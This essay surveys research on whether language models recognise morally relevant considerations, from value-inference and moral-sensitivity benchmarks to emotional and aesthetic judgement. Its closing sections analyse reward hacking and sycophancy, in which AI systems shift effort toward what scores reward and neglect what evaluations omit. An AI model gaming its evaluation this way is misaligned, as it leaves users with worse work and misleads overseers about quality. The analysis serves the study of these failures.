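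Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a biased person may reveal more about their values than a perfectly rational one to an observer who knows the bias. They used simulated people because inferences about a real person's values cannot be checked directly. Starting from a perfect planner, they altered one part at a time to produce biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They then measured how much the observer could learn about the simulated person's values. In small artificial environments, every bias except one had at least one setting at which the observer learned more than from a rational person. The exception was a model of how people weigh gains against losses.

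Their driving simulation shows why. A driver that planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way however much it cared about speed, so its behaviour removed almost none of the observer's uncertainty. A driver that planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if it cared enough about speed and merged otherwise, so its behaviour removed about half of the uncertainty.

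Similarly, if the widow always chooses perfectly, she turns down every offer whether she slightly prefers to stay or would be desperate to leave the other place. If she is noisily rational, the family can infer how much she cares from how often she refuses. The formula implies that she will refuse about 60% of offers when staying is worth 0.4 points more to her and about 95% when it is worth 3 points more.

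When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat other biases as random noise, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. If the widow refuses because she can't face the packing, an observer who treats her as noisily rational will become more certain every spring that she loves where she lives. But the observer in the study often did much better when it knew the type of bias, even if it was wrong about the strength.

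This doesn't refute the theorem, since Chan and colleagues told the observer which biases to expect. But it makes the problem look more manageable, because a rough idea of how people go wrong seems to help a lot, and people have written a great deal about procrastination. Chan and colleagues say that user studies are still needed.

### The Deep Value Benchmark

Researchers can also test which explanation a language model infers when the evidence is ambiguous. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatment options, and who all happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that has learned the underlying value will recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that has learned the coincidental pattern will recommend family doctors.

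The benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose. Ashkinaze and colleagues took 11 values, such as justice, loyalty to promises and tradition, and 20 surface preferences, such as formal or informal language. Each trial had two phases:

- In the examples, a user repeatedly chose between two AI tools, and the value always came with the same surface feature. For instance, the user might always prefer a formal tool that avoids harm to an informal tool that treats people justly.
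- In the test question, the researchers swapped the features, so the choice was between an informal tool that avoids harm and a formal tool that treats people justly. The model had to say which one this user would probably choose.

The score is the proportion of answers that follow the value, and random guessing would score about 0.50. Across more than 100,000 answers from nine OpenAI, Google and Meta models, the average was 0.30, and every model scored significantly below chance. The answers therefore reflected a pattern in the examples, but usually the surface one.

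Showing a model 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference. Larger models did no better. In three of five comparisons, the smaller model from the same family scored higher, though the differences were small. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, apparently because the surface features kept coming up in their reasoning. Telling them explicitly to follow the deeper value raised it only to 0.33. Results varied by value, with tradition reaching 0.51.

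The models may not have been making a mistake. The value and the surface feature always occur together in the examples, so the record supports both explanations equally. Suppose the widow keeps choosing carers who ask before they touch her things, and all of them are women. If the agency then offers a man who asks and a woman who doesn't, the carer's sex could easily matter more to her, since a carer also helps her in the shower. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the value-based answer isn't always the reasonable one, and suggest that comparisons between models may be more useful than the raw scores.

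So the benchmark largely measures a default guess. The results under explicit instruction are harder to explain this way, because a model that had identified the value and merely considered it a poor predictor should have switched to it when told to. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models could match options to values accurately if someone named the values for them. The difficulty seems to be working out which value a series of choices has in common. That counts as a failure to detect a value, at least for these models on this task.

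How serious this failure is depends on how well people would do at the same task, which the published comparisons don't show. When told which of two values a user preferred, people picked the matching tool 91% of the time, but they didn't have to infer the value from examples. The items are also rather abstract. For example, one is about whether a user would want contract software that minimises harm but never adapts, or software that corrects past errors and adapts. Many people might also go by the surface feature there.

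The nine models all date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models. Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) bears on the same question. It describes two models that received identical training on examples of preferences between cheeses. Before that, one had trained on documents that explained such preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values. Each model then extended its preferences in line with the explanation in its documents. As the theorem would lead one to expect, it took a written explanation, in addition to the cheese data, to determine the value behind the preferences.

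In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on one value at a time, using values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They then tested the models on more than 11,000 invented dilemmas in which two values conflicted. Training on examples of a value reliably made a model follow that value in new situations. This is more encouraging than the benchmark's result, though nobody had deliberately tied these values to a surface feature.

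Training the models on one value also changed how far they followed other values. The similarity between two values' descriptions hardly predicted this effect, with a correlation of only 0.05. The similarity between the patterns of activity inside a model as it applied the two values predicted it much better, with a correlation of 0.45. The measure of similar wording may just be crude. But the result would also make sense if a model trained on examples of "honesty" had learned something that only partly overlaps with what the developer meant.

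### Preferences as a stand-in for values

One of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs is close to revealed preference theory, which economists take seriously. The theory infers what people want from what they choose, and in its strictest form it implies that whatever the widow does is what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it an acceptable approximation in many cases, but they point out that failing to reach a goal doesn't show that someone wanted to fail.

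Much alignment research uses people's preferences as a stand-in for their values. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), some of them researchers at Google, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 82% used preferences in their place. Only 9% treated values as principles, and 91% didn't say whose values they meant.

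These figures probably overstate how common the habit is. Smart and colleagues collected papers that cited four well-known works, most of them about training models on human feedback, so the sample was bound to include a lot of work on preferences. The readers also disagreed fairly often. They gave the same answer about preferences or principles 86% of the time, but their agreement on whether a paper defined values at all was only modestly better than chance.

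The criticism doesn't depend on the exact percentages. The review builds on *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), in which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't treat preferences as the basis of alignment. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) describes the usual assumption that a preference is a value in concrete form, so a machine that matches people's preferences also matches their values. A resident who orders cake every afternoon but wishes she didn't want it is a simple counterexample.

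Gorman and Armstrong describe a less obvious case, in which researchers studying an online service found that people sometimes clicked more because they couldn't find what they were looking for. A system that treated clicks as preferences would have given them more of what frustrated them.

Gorman and Armstrong also simulated a video site on which some features of a video appeal to what users value and others, such as cliffhangers, exploit their weaknesses. A system that had information about both and was set to maximise completed views got users to finish about 77% of the videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else. A system that chose whatever users would value most got them to finish only 46%, but left them better off. Because Gorman and Armstrong built the distinction between values and weaknesses into the simulation, it can't show how large the effect is in real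 life, but it does show how a viewing record could make the worse system look better.

Leaving "values" undefined isn't always a fault. A developer can make a model more helpful without a theory of value, just as medical researchers can test a drug without a theory of health. Some developers also acknowledge the limits of their methods. Smart and colleagues quote a 2022 OpenAI paper which says that the company's training matched the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly its labellers and researchers, and not to human values more broadly.

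The critique mainly concerns what developers measure and reward. Before developers train a language model on those rewards, it has already learned from text in which people regret their choices, make excuses for them and wish they wanted something else. It may well have learned to distinguish what the widow chose from what she valued, even if its developer's comparisons record only choices.

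## What tests of current models have found

Researchers have begun to test directly whether language models can pick out what matters in a situation. Models do well when given a short, tidy story and asked for its moral considerations. The evidence is more mixed when unimportant facts surround the important ones. Models in the main studies are also told to look for moral considerations, so the results don't show what a model would notice by itself.

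### Finding the relevant facts

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested six models on moral sensitivity. They criticised most earlier tests for using stories that leave out irrelevant details, contain words like "steal" or "lie", and end with a dilemma. The writer of such a story picks out much of what matters morally before the model starts.

The study began with 12 stories of this kind from published research. Each model and a group of people recruited online had to list the morally relevant features of a story, weight them, explain why each one mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Then 590 other members of the public compared pairs of answers and picked the better one on each task. No model did significantly worse than the human group on any task, and four did better at identifying the relevant features.

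For a harder test, Kilov and colleagues took stories from an unpublished collection and had GPT-4o remove morally loaded words and add irrelevant details. A moral philosopher chose the best 12, and 586 new assessors compared the answers. This time three of the six models did significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered.

The researchers summarised each model's results as a coefficient, β, which works like the gap between two scores in the reward-model formula. If β is 0, assessors are equally likely to prefer the model's answer or the human one. The percentages below show how often assessors would prefer the model's answer, according to the formula.

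| Model | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% (β = 0.33) | no significant difference |
| o1 | 56% (β = 0.24) | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% (β = 0.17) | 47% (β = −0.14) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% (β = 0.14) | 41% (β = −0.35) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% (β = −0.21) |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

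These gaps are modest. Even Claude, which did worst on the new stories, would win about two comparisons in five. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the models, because it used the best of several human answers to each story but each model's first answer. The new stories contained more clutter than the published ones, and no model could have seen them in training, so it is hard to tell how much each difference contributed to the drop.

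On the new stories, Claude and Gemini were also worse than people at weighting the features. But no model differed significantly from people in explaining why the features mattered or in reaching a conclusion. The models' weakness therefore seems to have been more in noticing features than in understanding them. However, each model explained only the features it had listed, so a model that overlooked the widow's silence in the car would not have had to explain it.

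Kilov and colleagues also recruited professional moral philosophers to answer the new stories, expecting them to do better than lay people, but they did no better on any of the tasks. Philosophers may have no special talent for noticing what matters in everyday life, or the members of the public who assessed their answers may have failed to recognise it. If the assessors did fail to recognise it, they may have missed good points in the models' answers too, a problem that gets worse as the system being graded gets better.

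### Emotional passages that change the answer

Irrelevant details can also affect a judgement when the model has all the facts it needs. Psychologists have reported that people help strangers more when they can smell cinnamon rolls and less when a lawnmower is running nearby. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, looked for a similar effect in four models. They placed a short, irrelevant passage before each moral question. The passage described something pleasant, such as a picnic, something neutral, or something unpleasant, such as a foul-smelling drunk at a railway station.

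In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, the probability that each model chose the action that follows the moral rule was:

| Model | No passage | Neutral passage | Unpleasant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Shaw and colleagues emphasise that such passages can shift moral judgements by over 30%, but that figure comes from Llama, a very small model. Neutral passages produced about two thirds of the same downward shift, which suggests that any long preamble disrupted its judgements. The judgements of GPT-4.1, by far the most capable of the four models, shifted by about one percentage point.

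GPT-4.1 was less steady when judging whether everyday actions were wrong. It gave "It's wrong" a probability of 29% with no passage, 33% after an unpleasant one and 35% after a neutral one. So irrelevant text influenced its judgments, but apparently not because the text was unpleasant. The models' verdicts also shifted, though less predictably, on longer disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

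In the clear-cut cases, the models had to answer "A" or "B" immediately. Letting them reason first shrank the effect but didn't eliminate it. Telling them to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help and made some of them worse. In one case, Qwen reasoned that a person who had just had an unpleasant experience might be in a bad mood, and used this to work out what that person would probably do. Qwen seems to have predicted human behaviour when it was supposed to make a moral choice, an understandable confusion for a system trained mainly to predict human text.

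The study measures which answer a model picks from a short fixed list, so it gives little evidence about whether the model detects what is relevant. A model could recognise that the drunk is irrelevant and still answer differently after reading about him. The result bears on whether a model acts on what it recognises, but only in the limited sense of picking an action in an imaginary case. It is a bad sign for small models working without reasoning, but much less worrying for a care-home system built on a model like GPT-4.1 or better.

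### Comparing a model with itself

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on the 2025 study, reach a more optimistic conclusion in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They introduce MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 short moral stories. They gave each story to eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for all its morally relevant features. They then asked again after adding something irrelevant, which could be one of Shaw and colleagues' emotional passages, scattered details such as ticking clocks and creaking chairs, or an unrelated earlier chat with a user.

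If the added details are irrelevant, a model that picks out the right features should list the same ones with and without them. The model's answer to the story without the details is the standard for its answer to the story with them, so nobody has to decide which features are correct or how good an answer is. A person does have to confirm that the details don't matter morally, but that is a much easier question. Two experts who checked a sample of 30 stories with added details agreed almost completely that the details were irrelevant.

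To compare the lists, the researchers used a separate model that turns each feature into a long list of numbers, so that features with similar meanings get numbers pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if the directions are identical. For each feature a in the clean list A, they found its closest match b in the cluttered list B, and then averaged:

S(A→B) = (1/|A|) × Σ max cos(a, b)

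Here |A| is the number of features in A, the sum is over every a in A, and the maximum is over every b in B. They also did the calculation with A and B swapped, in case one list was longer.

The average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model. Any two lists of moral considerations will share some language, so the researchers also compared each model's lists for pairs of unrelated stories, which gave floors of 0.57 to 0.69. Every model stayed well above its own floor under every kind of clutter. A tiny model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) sometimes fell to about the floor, so the measure can detect at least a gross failure.

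The clutter did change the number of features that most of the models listed. Kilov and colleagues think the models were mainly dividing up the same content differently, but they accept that their measure may be too coarse to detect real changes.

Suppose a model lists 12 features of the widow's situation, but when irrelevant details are added, it omits the dread and keeps the other 11. If those 11 match at 0.87 and the closest match for the dread is only 0.60, the average is still about 0.85. The score would hardly change even if the model dropped the most important consideration in the case.

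The paper also does not report how closely a model's lists agree when it reads the same clean story twice. Without that baseline, the effect of the clutter is unclear, because it would be almost nothing if the lists typically agree at 0.86 but large if they agree at 0.97. The floors show that the models were still describing the right story, which is a rather low standard for the best models of early 2026.

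### Why stability isn't enough

Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model could be perfectly stable by giving stock answers. A model that answered every story with "honesty, harm, fairness, consent" would get a similarity of 1, whatever anyone added to the story. The floor offers some protection, because this model would give the same list for unrelated stories, so its floor would also be 1 and its score could never exceed it. But the researchers calculated the floors from stories about different kinds of concern in different parts of life, so a model with one stock list for family duties and another for fraud at work could pass easily. It would write "autonomy, filial duty, safety" about every elderly parent and miss details particular to one case, such as this parent's breakfasts.

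One remedy would be to add the opposite test, which changes a small but relevant fact that should change the list. If the test replaces the friend at breakfast with a woman who bullies the widow, a sensitive model should stop listing the breakfasts as a reason to stay. A model with a stock list for elderly parents would still list the breakfasts.

The way the researchers chose the stories is a more serious limitation for the present question. GPT-5.4 wrote more than 4,500 stories, and the researchers scored them with a dictionary of about 3,270 words that people associate with moral concerns, such as "betrayal" and "dignity". They rejected stories that scored too low and gave priority to those that scored highest. A story that implies its moral content without such words, such as one in which an old woman goes quiet as the car passes a building, would probably have been rejected. MORPH-1K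 therefore can't show that a model recognises considerations that formal measures miss, because every story in it had to score high enough on a formal measure of moral content.

The resulting stories are fairly explicit, which leaves little for a model to detect. In one, a woman wants to hire an agency to care for elderly relatives, replacing a family ritual for sharing out that care. The story mentions that the ritual puts pressure on the same women to do unpaid work, and it ends with the question of whether loyalty sometimes means revising inherited roles. The 2025 study instead removed morally loaded words, so its stories, though there are only 12, are more like the widow's file.

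The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. In the 2025 study, people judged whether older models gave good answers, while MORPH-1K measured whether newer models gave consistent ones. The newer models' answers are very likely better, but MORPH-1K doesn't show this, because consistent answers can still be mediocre. Having people assess the newer models' responses to the 2025 stories would settle much of the question.

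Both studies asked models to list morally relevant features, a request that implied there were some to find. The results therefore support only the claim that models can detect such features when asked. The widow's relatives are more likely to ask which home offers the best value. They most need to know whether a model would mention the dread in reply, and neither study tested that.

### Reasons that philosophers would expect

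Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, instead asked experts in advance what a good answer should contain. The 53 experts, all trained in moral philosophy, wrote more than 23,000 marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and a model judges whether an answer satisfies it. The dilemmas range from whether to eat an unappetising meal a friend has cooked to whether an AI research agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

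One paper's tests mainly graded the written reasoning of 14 models rather than their final answers. On average, the reasoning met 53% of the criteria for identifying relevant considerations, according to the paper's table (its text gives a lower figure). It met 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice. In a dilemma about using AI for mental health support, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to consider the patients.

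People might not do much better than that 53%. When Chiu and colleagues had experts write careful 500-word answers to 30 of the dilemmas, two groups averaged 0.53 and 0.55 overall, where 1 would mean satisfying every criterion. People trying to give useful advice don't mention everything a philosopher could think of. The results for Gemini and other closed models are also hard to interpret, because their developers often release only a summary of the reasoning. The patients may have come up in a part of the reasoning that the summary left out.

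Chiu and colleagues also asked models to reason within particular moral theories. The models did best with Kantian ethics, which centres on duties, and utilitarianism, which adds up pleasure and pain, satisfying about 65% of the criteria for each, compared with 58% for Aristotelian virtue ethics. The difference is small but interesting, because virtue ethics is the tradition of McDowell and Nussbaum and relies most on judgement that nobody can turn into rules. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the models may have done better with the other two theories because those are more common in academic writing.

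In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the benchmark underestimates the models because it gave them a different task from the philosophers. The philosophers listed everything a good answer should cover, whereas the models wrote an answer. So Zhu and Lazar asked models to write marking criteria too. The criteria from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had listed, as scored by the same model judge.

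The researchers then looked for considerations that appeared only in a model's list or only in the philosophers', using the 100 dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most to add. On average, a model's list left out about two of the philosophers' considerations and included about five that the philosophers hadn't mentioned. GPT-5.4 added more than seven per dilemma. This is the best evidence so far that models can find considerations that qualified people leave out. It would be stronger if philosophers had rated the additions, since a longer list will contain more unique items whether or not they matter.

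In Zhu and Lazar's results, four small, old models covered 81% to 86% of the philosophers' considerations, and one of them, Mistral 7B, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the measure can barely distinguish a weak model from one of the best. Zhu and Lazar take the result as evidence of the small models' moral knowledge, and perhaps almost any language model knows the standard considerations. But the judge may also have been generous, accepting "considers the resident's feelings" as a match for something much more specific.

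Another of their corrections seems more doubtful. They found that 44% of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's requirement that criteria be general, and rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18 points on average. But the philosophers' instructions also required each criterion to be specific to its dilemma, and specific criteria are usually harder to satisfy. "Notices that the staff talk to her as if to a child" is harder to satisfy than "Mentions respect for the resident", but it's the one that would help the widow.

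For the widow's family, the most useful result is that models list more considerations when writing criteria than they raise in ordinary answers. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89% of the philosophers' considerations in its criteria, but its ordinary answers to the same dilemmas scored only 71%. For the smallest model, the figures were 81% and 54%. Some of this gap is reasonable selection, as with the human experts, but it also fits the suggestion that a model can represent more than its output shows. A family who wanted the full list would therefore do well to ask for it.

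### Whether more capable models do better

If recognition comes with capability, more capable models should do better on these tests. *MoReBench* seems to count against this. Scores on it had almost no correlation with scores on tests of mathematics, programming or general knowledge, or with users' preferences. The correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.22, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one. In several families of models, the largest model didn't get the highest score.

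This evidence is weaker than it looks. With about 14 models, a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true one of 0.6. The models were also all strong reasoning models from the same period, and their similarity makes any relationship harder to detect, much as height hardly predicts success among professional basketball players. Smaller models often wrote longer reasoning, which gave them more chances to satisfy a criterion. When Chiu and colleagues adjusted for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families.

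Zhu and Lazar's figures cover a wider range of ability. The four small models' ordinary answers scored 53% to 58% on the philosophers' original criteria, compared with 68% to 72% for those of the three leading models. Capability therefore seems to help, at least up to the level of a good modern model, but it is unclear whether it helps beyond that. In the Deep Value Benchmark, larger models were no better at working out which value lay behind a user's choices.

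### Competence and imitation

All of these tests grade what a model writes. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) argue in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* that this isn't enough. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. A model performs well if it recommends the right home, even if it does so because "stay near friends" is a common phrase in advice columns. To be competent, it would have to recommend the home because of what this friend means to this woman.

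The distinction between imitation and competence matters because imitation tends to fail on unusual cases. Haas and colleagues think competence is the best available evidence that a model will keep behaving well once huge numbers of people rely on it. UAB, the university where one of the paper's authors works, gives the example of deciding who should receive an organ transplant, where a plausible answer that isn't based on sound reasoning could be fatal.

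Haas and colleagues want developers to use both adversarial tests, which try to expose imitation, and confirmatory tests, which look for positive signs of competence. An adversarial test might use a case that resembles a familiar one but has a different answer. For example, in most stories about relatives who overrule an old woman's refusal to move, the relatives are wrong. The test could add a letter the woman wrote years ago, asking her daughter to overrule her if she ever became too frightened to leave. A model that has learned only the usual moral will defend her refusal despite the letter. A confirmatory test might remove the letter and check that both the recommendation and the reasons for it change.

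They add that people around the world who use these models disagree about morality, so matching one group's judgements isn't a satisfactory standard. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) similarly objects that existing evaluations mostly check whether models agree with human judgements.

The studies described above meet the standard only in part. MORPH-1K checks that irrelevant facts don't change a model's answer, but not that relevant ones do. *MoReBench* grades reasons as well as conclusions, but a model can give a good reason that didn't influence its conclusion, as people do. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn that fluent and emotionally expressive language gives readers a strong impression of a mind behind it, even when the evidence for one is poor. This is a good reason to distrust our impressions of a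 model's sensitivity, but it isn't evidence that the sensitivity is missing.

How much this matters depends on what "recognise" means. Imitation may be enough for detection, since a model that flags the line about the car has detected it whatever its reason. Understanding requires more, because a model that understands the dread should also handle new versions of the case correctly. Testing for competence in Haas and colleagues' sense is therefore largely testing for understanding, but competence also requires that the understanding guide what the model does.

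### Emotional understanding

Models do best on tests of emotion, and they easily beat the human average in Schlegel and colleagues' study. Those tests are multiple choice and have an answer key. It is harder to tell whether models can judge real conversations, which have no answer key.

Aakriti Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared how experts, crowdworkers and language models rated 200 real conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. They rated the supporter's replies on points such as whether they validated the other person's feelings. Experts agreed with one another much more on some points than on others. Their agreement is a sensible baseline, because a model cannot be expected to agree with experts more than they agree among themselves. The models came close to that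 baseline and were more reliable than the crowdworkers.

The result is evidence that a model can detect something quite subtle. A model that can tell when a reply brushes somebody's feelings aside should also be able to notice staff at the care home doing the same, provided it has a record of what they said. A transcript would not include their tone of voice, so the model would miss a sing-song voice.

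Models are also good at writing supportive replies. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova et al., 2025) found that people rated AI replies to personal stories as more compassionate than replies by trained crisis-line workers, even when they knew which replies came from AI. But the raters weren't the people in distress, and a compassionate tone is weak evidence that a model has understood a particular person, because models can apply that tone to anything. None of this research provides evidence about appreciation.

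### Taste in writing and research

Taste is a harder test, because people who have it often can't say what they are responding to. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Philippe Laban and Chien-Sheng Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, collected more than 4,700 judgements about which of two pieces of writing was better. Leading language models, including some that excelled at reasoning, predicted these judgements barely better than chance. A model the researchers trained on edits by professional writers got 74% right.

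*Beyond Correctness* (2025), by Shuangshuang Ying and colleagues, had a similar result. It used pairs of creative texts that were equally correct and similar in length, so that they differed only in subjective quality. Language models acting as judges agreed with people's preferences about 54% of the time, and ordinary reward models about 53%. Reward models that wrote out their reasoning before giving a score agreed 82% of the time. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better without special training. Still, the results suggest that models can learn what they need to judge good writing, and that the usual ways of training and prompting them didn't bring this out.

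The same seems to be true of producing good writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and AI models to imitate award-winning authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the human versions when the models had only instructions and examples, but preferred the AI versions when the researchers trained a model on an author's complete works. The researchers didn't have to define the author's style, which supports the reply to Polanyi that a network can learn what people can't state. However, the model acted on these qualities of style only after training aimed at them.

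Research ideas are harder still to judge, because even experts are often wrong about them. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) tested whether human experts and language models could predict which of two competing AI research ideas would do better in experiments. On ideas about language processing, the experts were right 49% of the time, about the same as chance. A specially trained model that could look up earlier papers was right 64% of the time, but leading models without this training did no better than chance. Because the experts did so poorly, beating them doesn't require much taste. The study also defines the better idea as the one that scored higher on benchmarks, which leaves out whether the idea was interesting or important.

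Where people do have some skill, models don't always match it, as METR found when it had them score philosophical arguments.

For *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), Jingqi Tong and colleagues trained a model on about 700,000 pairs of papers, in which one paper had received many more citations than the other. The model was better than leading general models at predicting which papers would have more impact, including in fields outside its training data. Its predictions are impressive, but they rely on citations as the measure of good science. A researcher with taste might choose an unfashionable problem because she thinks others are wrong to ignore it, and a model trained on citations would probably rate that choice poorly.

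## Whether a system trained on incomplete measures would act on what it recognises

Nearly all training scores leave something out, as citation counts do. The care-home system could find the line about the car, explain the widow's dread well and still recommend the building, if rankings that ignored such details had earned the best scores in training. Economists have studied a similar problem in employees for decades, since employers also tend to pay for what they can measure.

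### Paying for part of the job

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) examine jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the work. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills that the tests cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her students answers to the statewide tests to improve her own rating. She presumably knew that this taught them nothing. A teacher can therefore recognise what her students are missing and still have a reason not to teach it.

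Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest result is about a building contractor. The customer can measure whether he finishes on time, but not whether he is courteous, careful about details or helpful with advice. They assume that an hour of work is equally demanding for the contractor whichever part of the job he spends it on, and that he will happily do a certain amount of work without a bonus, divided however the customer likes. They also assume that the job is worthless to the customer if the contractor entirely neglects the unmeasured part. Under these assumptions, any bonus for punctuality reduces his effort on the unmeasured part to zero, because he can earn more by moving time from advice to the schedule without working any harder, so the customer does best to pay a fixed fee.

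Real contractors are rarely that responsive, and the result weakens if the assumptions change. When the two kinds of work support each other, as when fluent reading makes it easier for students to think critically, rewarding the measured kind does less harm and can help. The problem also disappears if the employer can observe the total value of the work and let the worker keep it. A café owner, for example, has little reason to be rude to her regulars, because she loses money if they stop coming.

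Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest splitting jobs so that one person does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. A developer could copy this by having one model, trained heavily on scores, compare fees and fall rates while a different model reads the family's letters. Somebody would still have to combine their advice. A developer could also copy the fixed fee by relying on what a model learned from text and not training it on scores, but few would accept that, since training on scores has driven so much recent progress.

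### The same problem in an AI system

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, a preprint from March, apply this analysis to AI. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to encourage. In their model, the quality of a piece of work has N dimensions and the evaluation covers K of them, where K is smaller than N. For each dimension, w is how much it really matters and r is how much the score rewards it. A further number, λ, is the weight that the score has in the system's behaviour, and the rest of the weight goes to what really matters. The system then behaves as if each dimension had this effective weight:

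- scored dimensions: λr + (1 − λ)w
- unscored dimensions: (1 − λ)w

The system has limited effort, such as computing time, and each additional unit of effort on a dimension improves it less than the one before. Wang and Huang prove that the system puts less effort into the unscored dimensions than people would want, and that its work is less valuable overall than it could have been.

A small case shows how this works. Suppose the care-home system has one unit of effort to divide between comparing fees and medical risks, which its score covers, and finding out how the staff treat residents, which the score leaves out. Both matter equally, so w = 1 for each, and r = 1 for the scored part. The quality of each part is the square root of the effort, so four times the effort gives twice the quality. If a and b are the two effective weights, the system chooses its effort on the scored part, e, to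 maximise

a√e + b√(1 − e)

The best choice is e = a² / (a² + b²), which gives these results:

| λ | Effective weights (scored, unscored) | Split of effort | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 50/50 | 1.414 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 80/20 | 1.342 |
| 0.9 | 1, 0.1 | about 99/1 | about 1.09 |

The total value can understate the damage. At λ = 0.5 it falls by about 5%, but the quality of the work on how staff treat residents falls by 37%. At λ = 0.9 the total falls by 23% and the quality of that work by 86%. A family might well be satisfied with the average recommendation and never learn why their mother is miserable.

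Even when an evaluation measures a dimension, a system may put too little effort into it because the score gives it too little weight. Wang and Huang's example is sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. If human raters find it hard to tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasant mistake, the reward model will give pleasantness too much weight relative to accuracy, and the system will put too much effort into pleasing people.

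### Neglect without ignorance

In these equations, the unscored dimension always keeps some weight, (1 − λ)w. A system that had no idea how staff treat residents could hardly devote even 1% of its effort to finding out. The model therefore assumes that the system's conduct responds at least a little to everything that matters, and describes how far the score pulls effort away from the unscored dimension. It does not imply that training on a score would destroy the system's ability to detect or explain what the score omits.

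It doesn't show that the system has this ability, either. Wang and Huang use the weights to summarise behaviour, and say the system need only act as if it were maximising the weighted sum. They suggest estimating λ by comparing a system's behaviour when it is and isn't being evaluated, but they report no estimates, so the paper doesn't establish whether a current model is closer to the second row of the table or the third. If effort and quality were related differently, the system could also put no effort into the unscored part.

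Work on scored considerations will also help with some unscored ones. A system that reads the whole file carefully to get the widow's medication right is also more likely to find the line about the car. Wang and Huang accept that such overlaps reduce the distortion, though they won't remove it unless the unscored dimensions perfectly complement the scored ones.

They also argue that the problem gets worse as systems acquire more tools, because tools interact. One tool might let the care-home system read family emails and another might let it phone the homes. A system with both also has to avoid telling a sales manager what the widow wrote about her husband's death. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one dimension to evaluate, 5 tools produce 15 dimensions and 50 tools produce 1,275. If the developer runs three checks per tool, and each check covers one dimension, the checks cover all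 15 dimensions in the small system but only 150, or about 12%, in the large one.

### When one number is enough

Wang and Huang reject the idea that one judge's overall score for the outcome could replace 1,275 separate checks. A single score means K = 1, they say, so it leaves almost all of the quality outside the evaluation's control.

This answer seems mistaken. Suppose the single score equals the true value of the work, so that in the care-home case it adds the quality of both parts equally. K is then 1 and N is 2, as in Wang and Huang's objection. But a system that maximises this score will divide its effort 50/50, whatever λ is, because the score and the true objective agree. In the formula, r equals w for both parts, so the effective weights are λw + (1 − λ)w = w.

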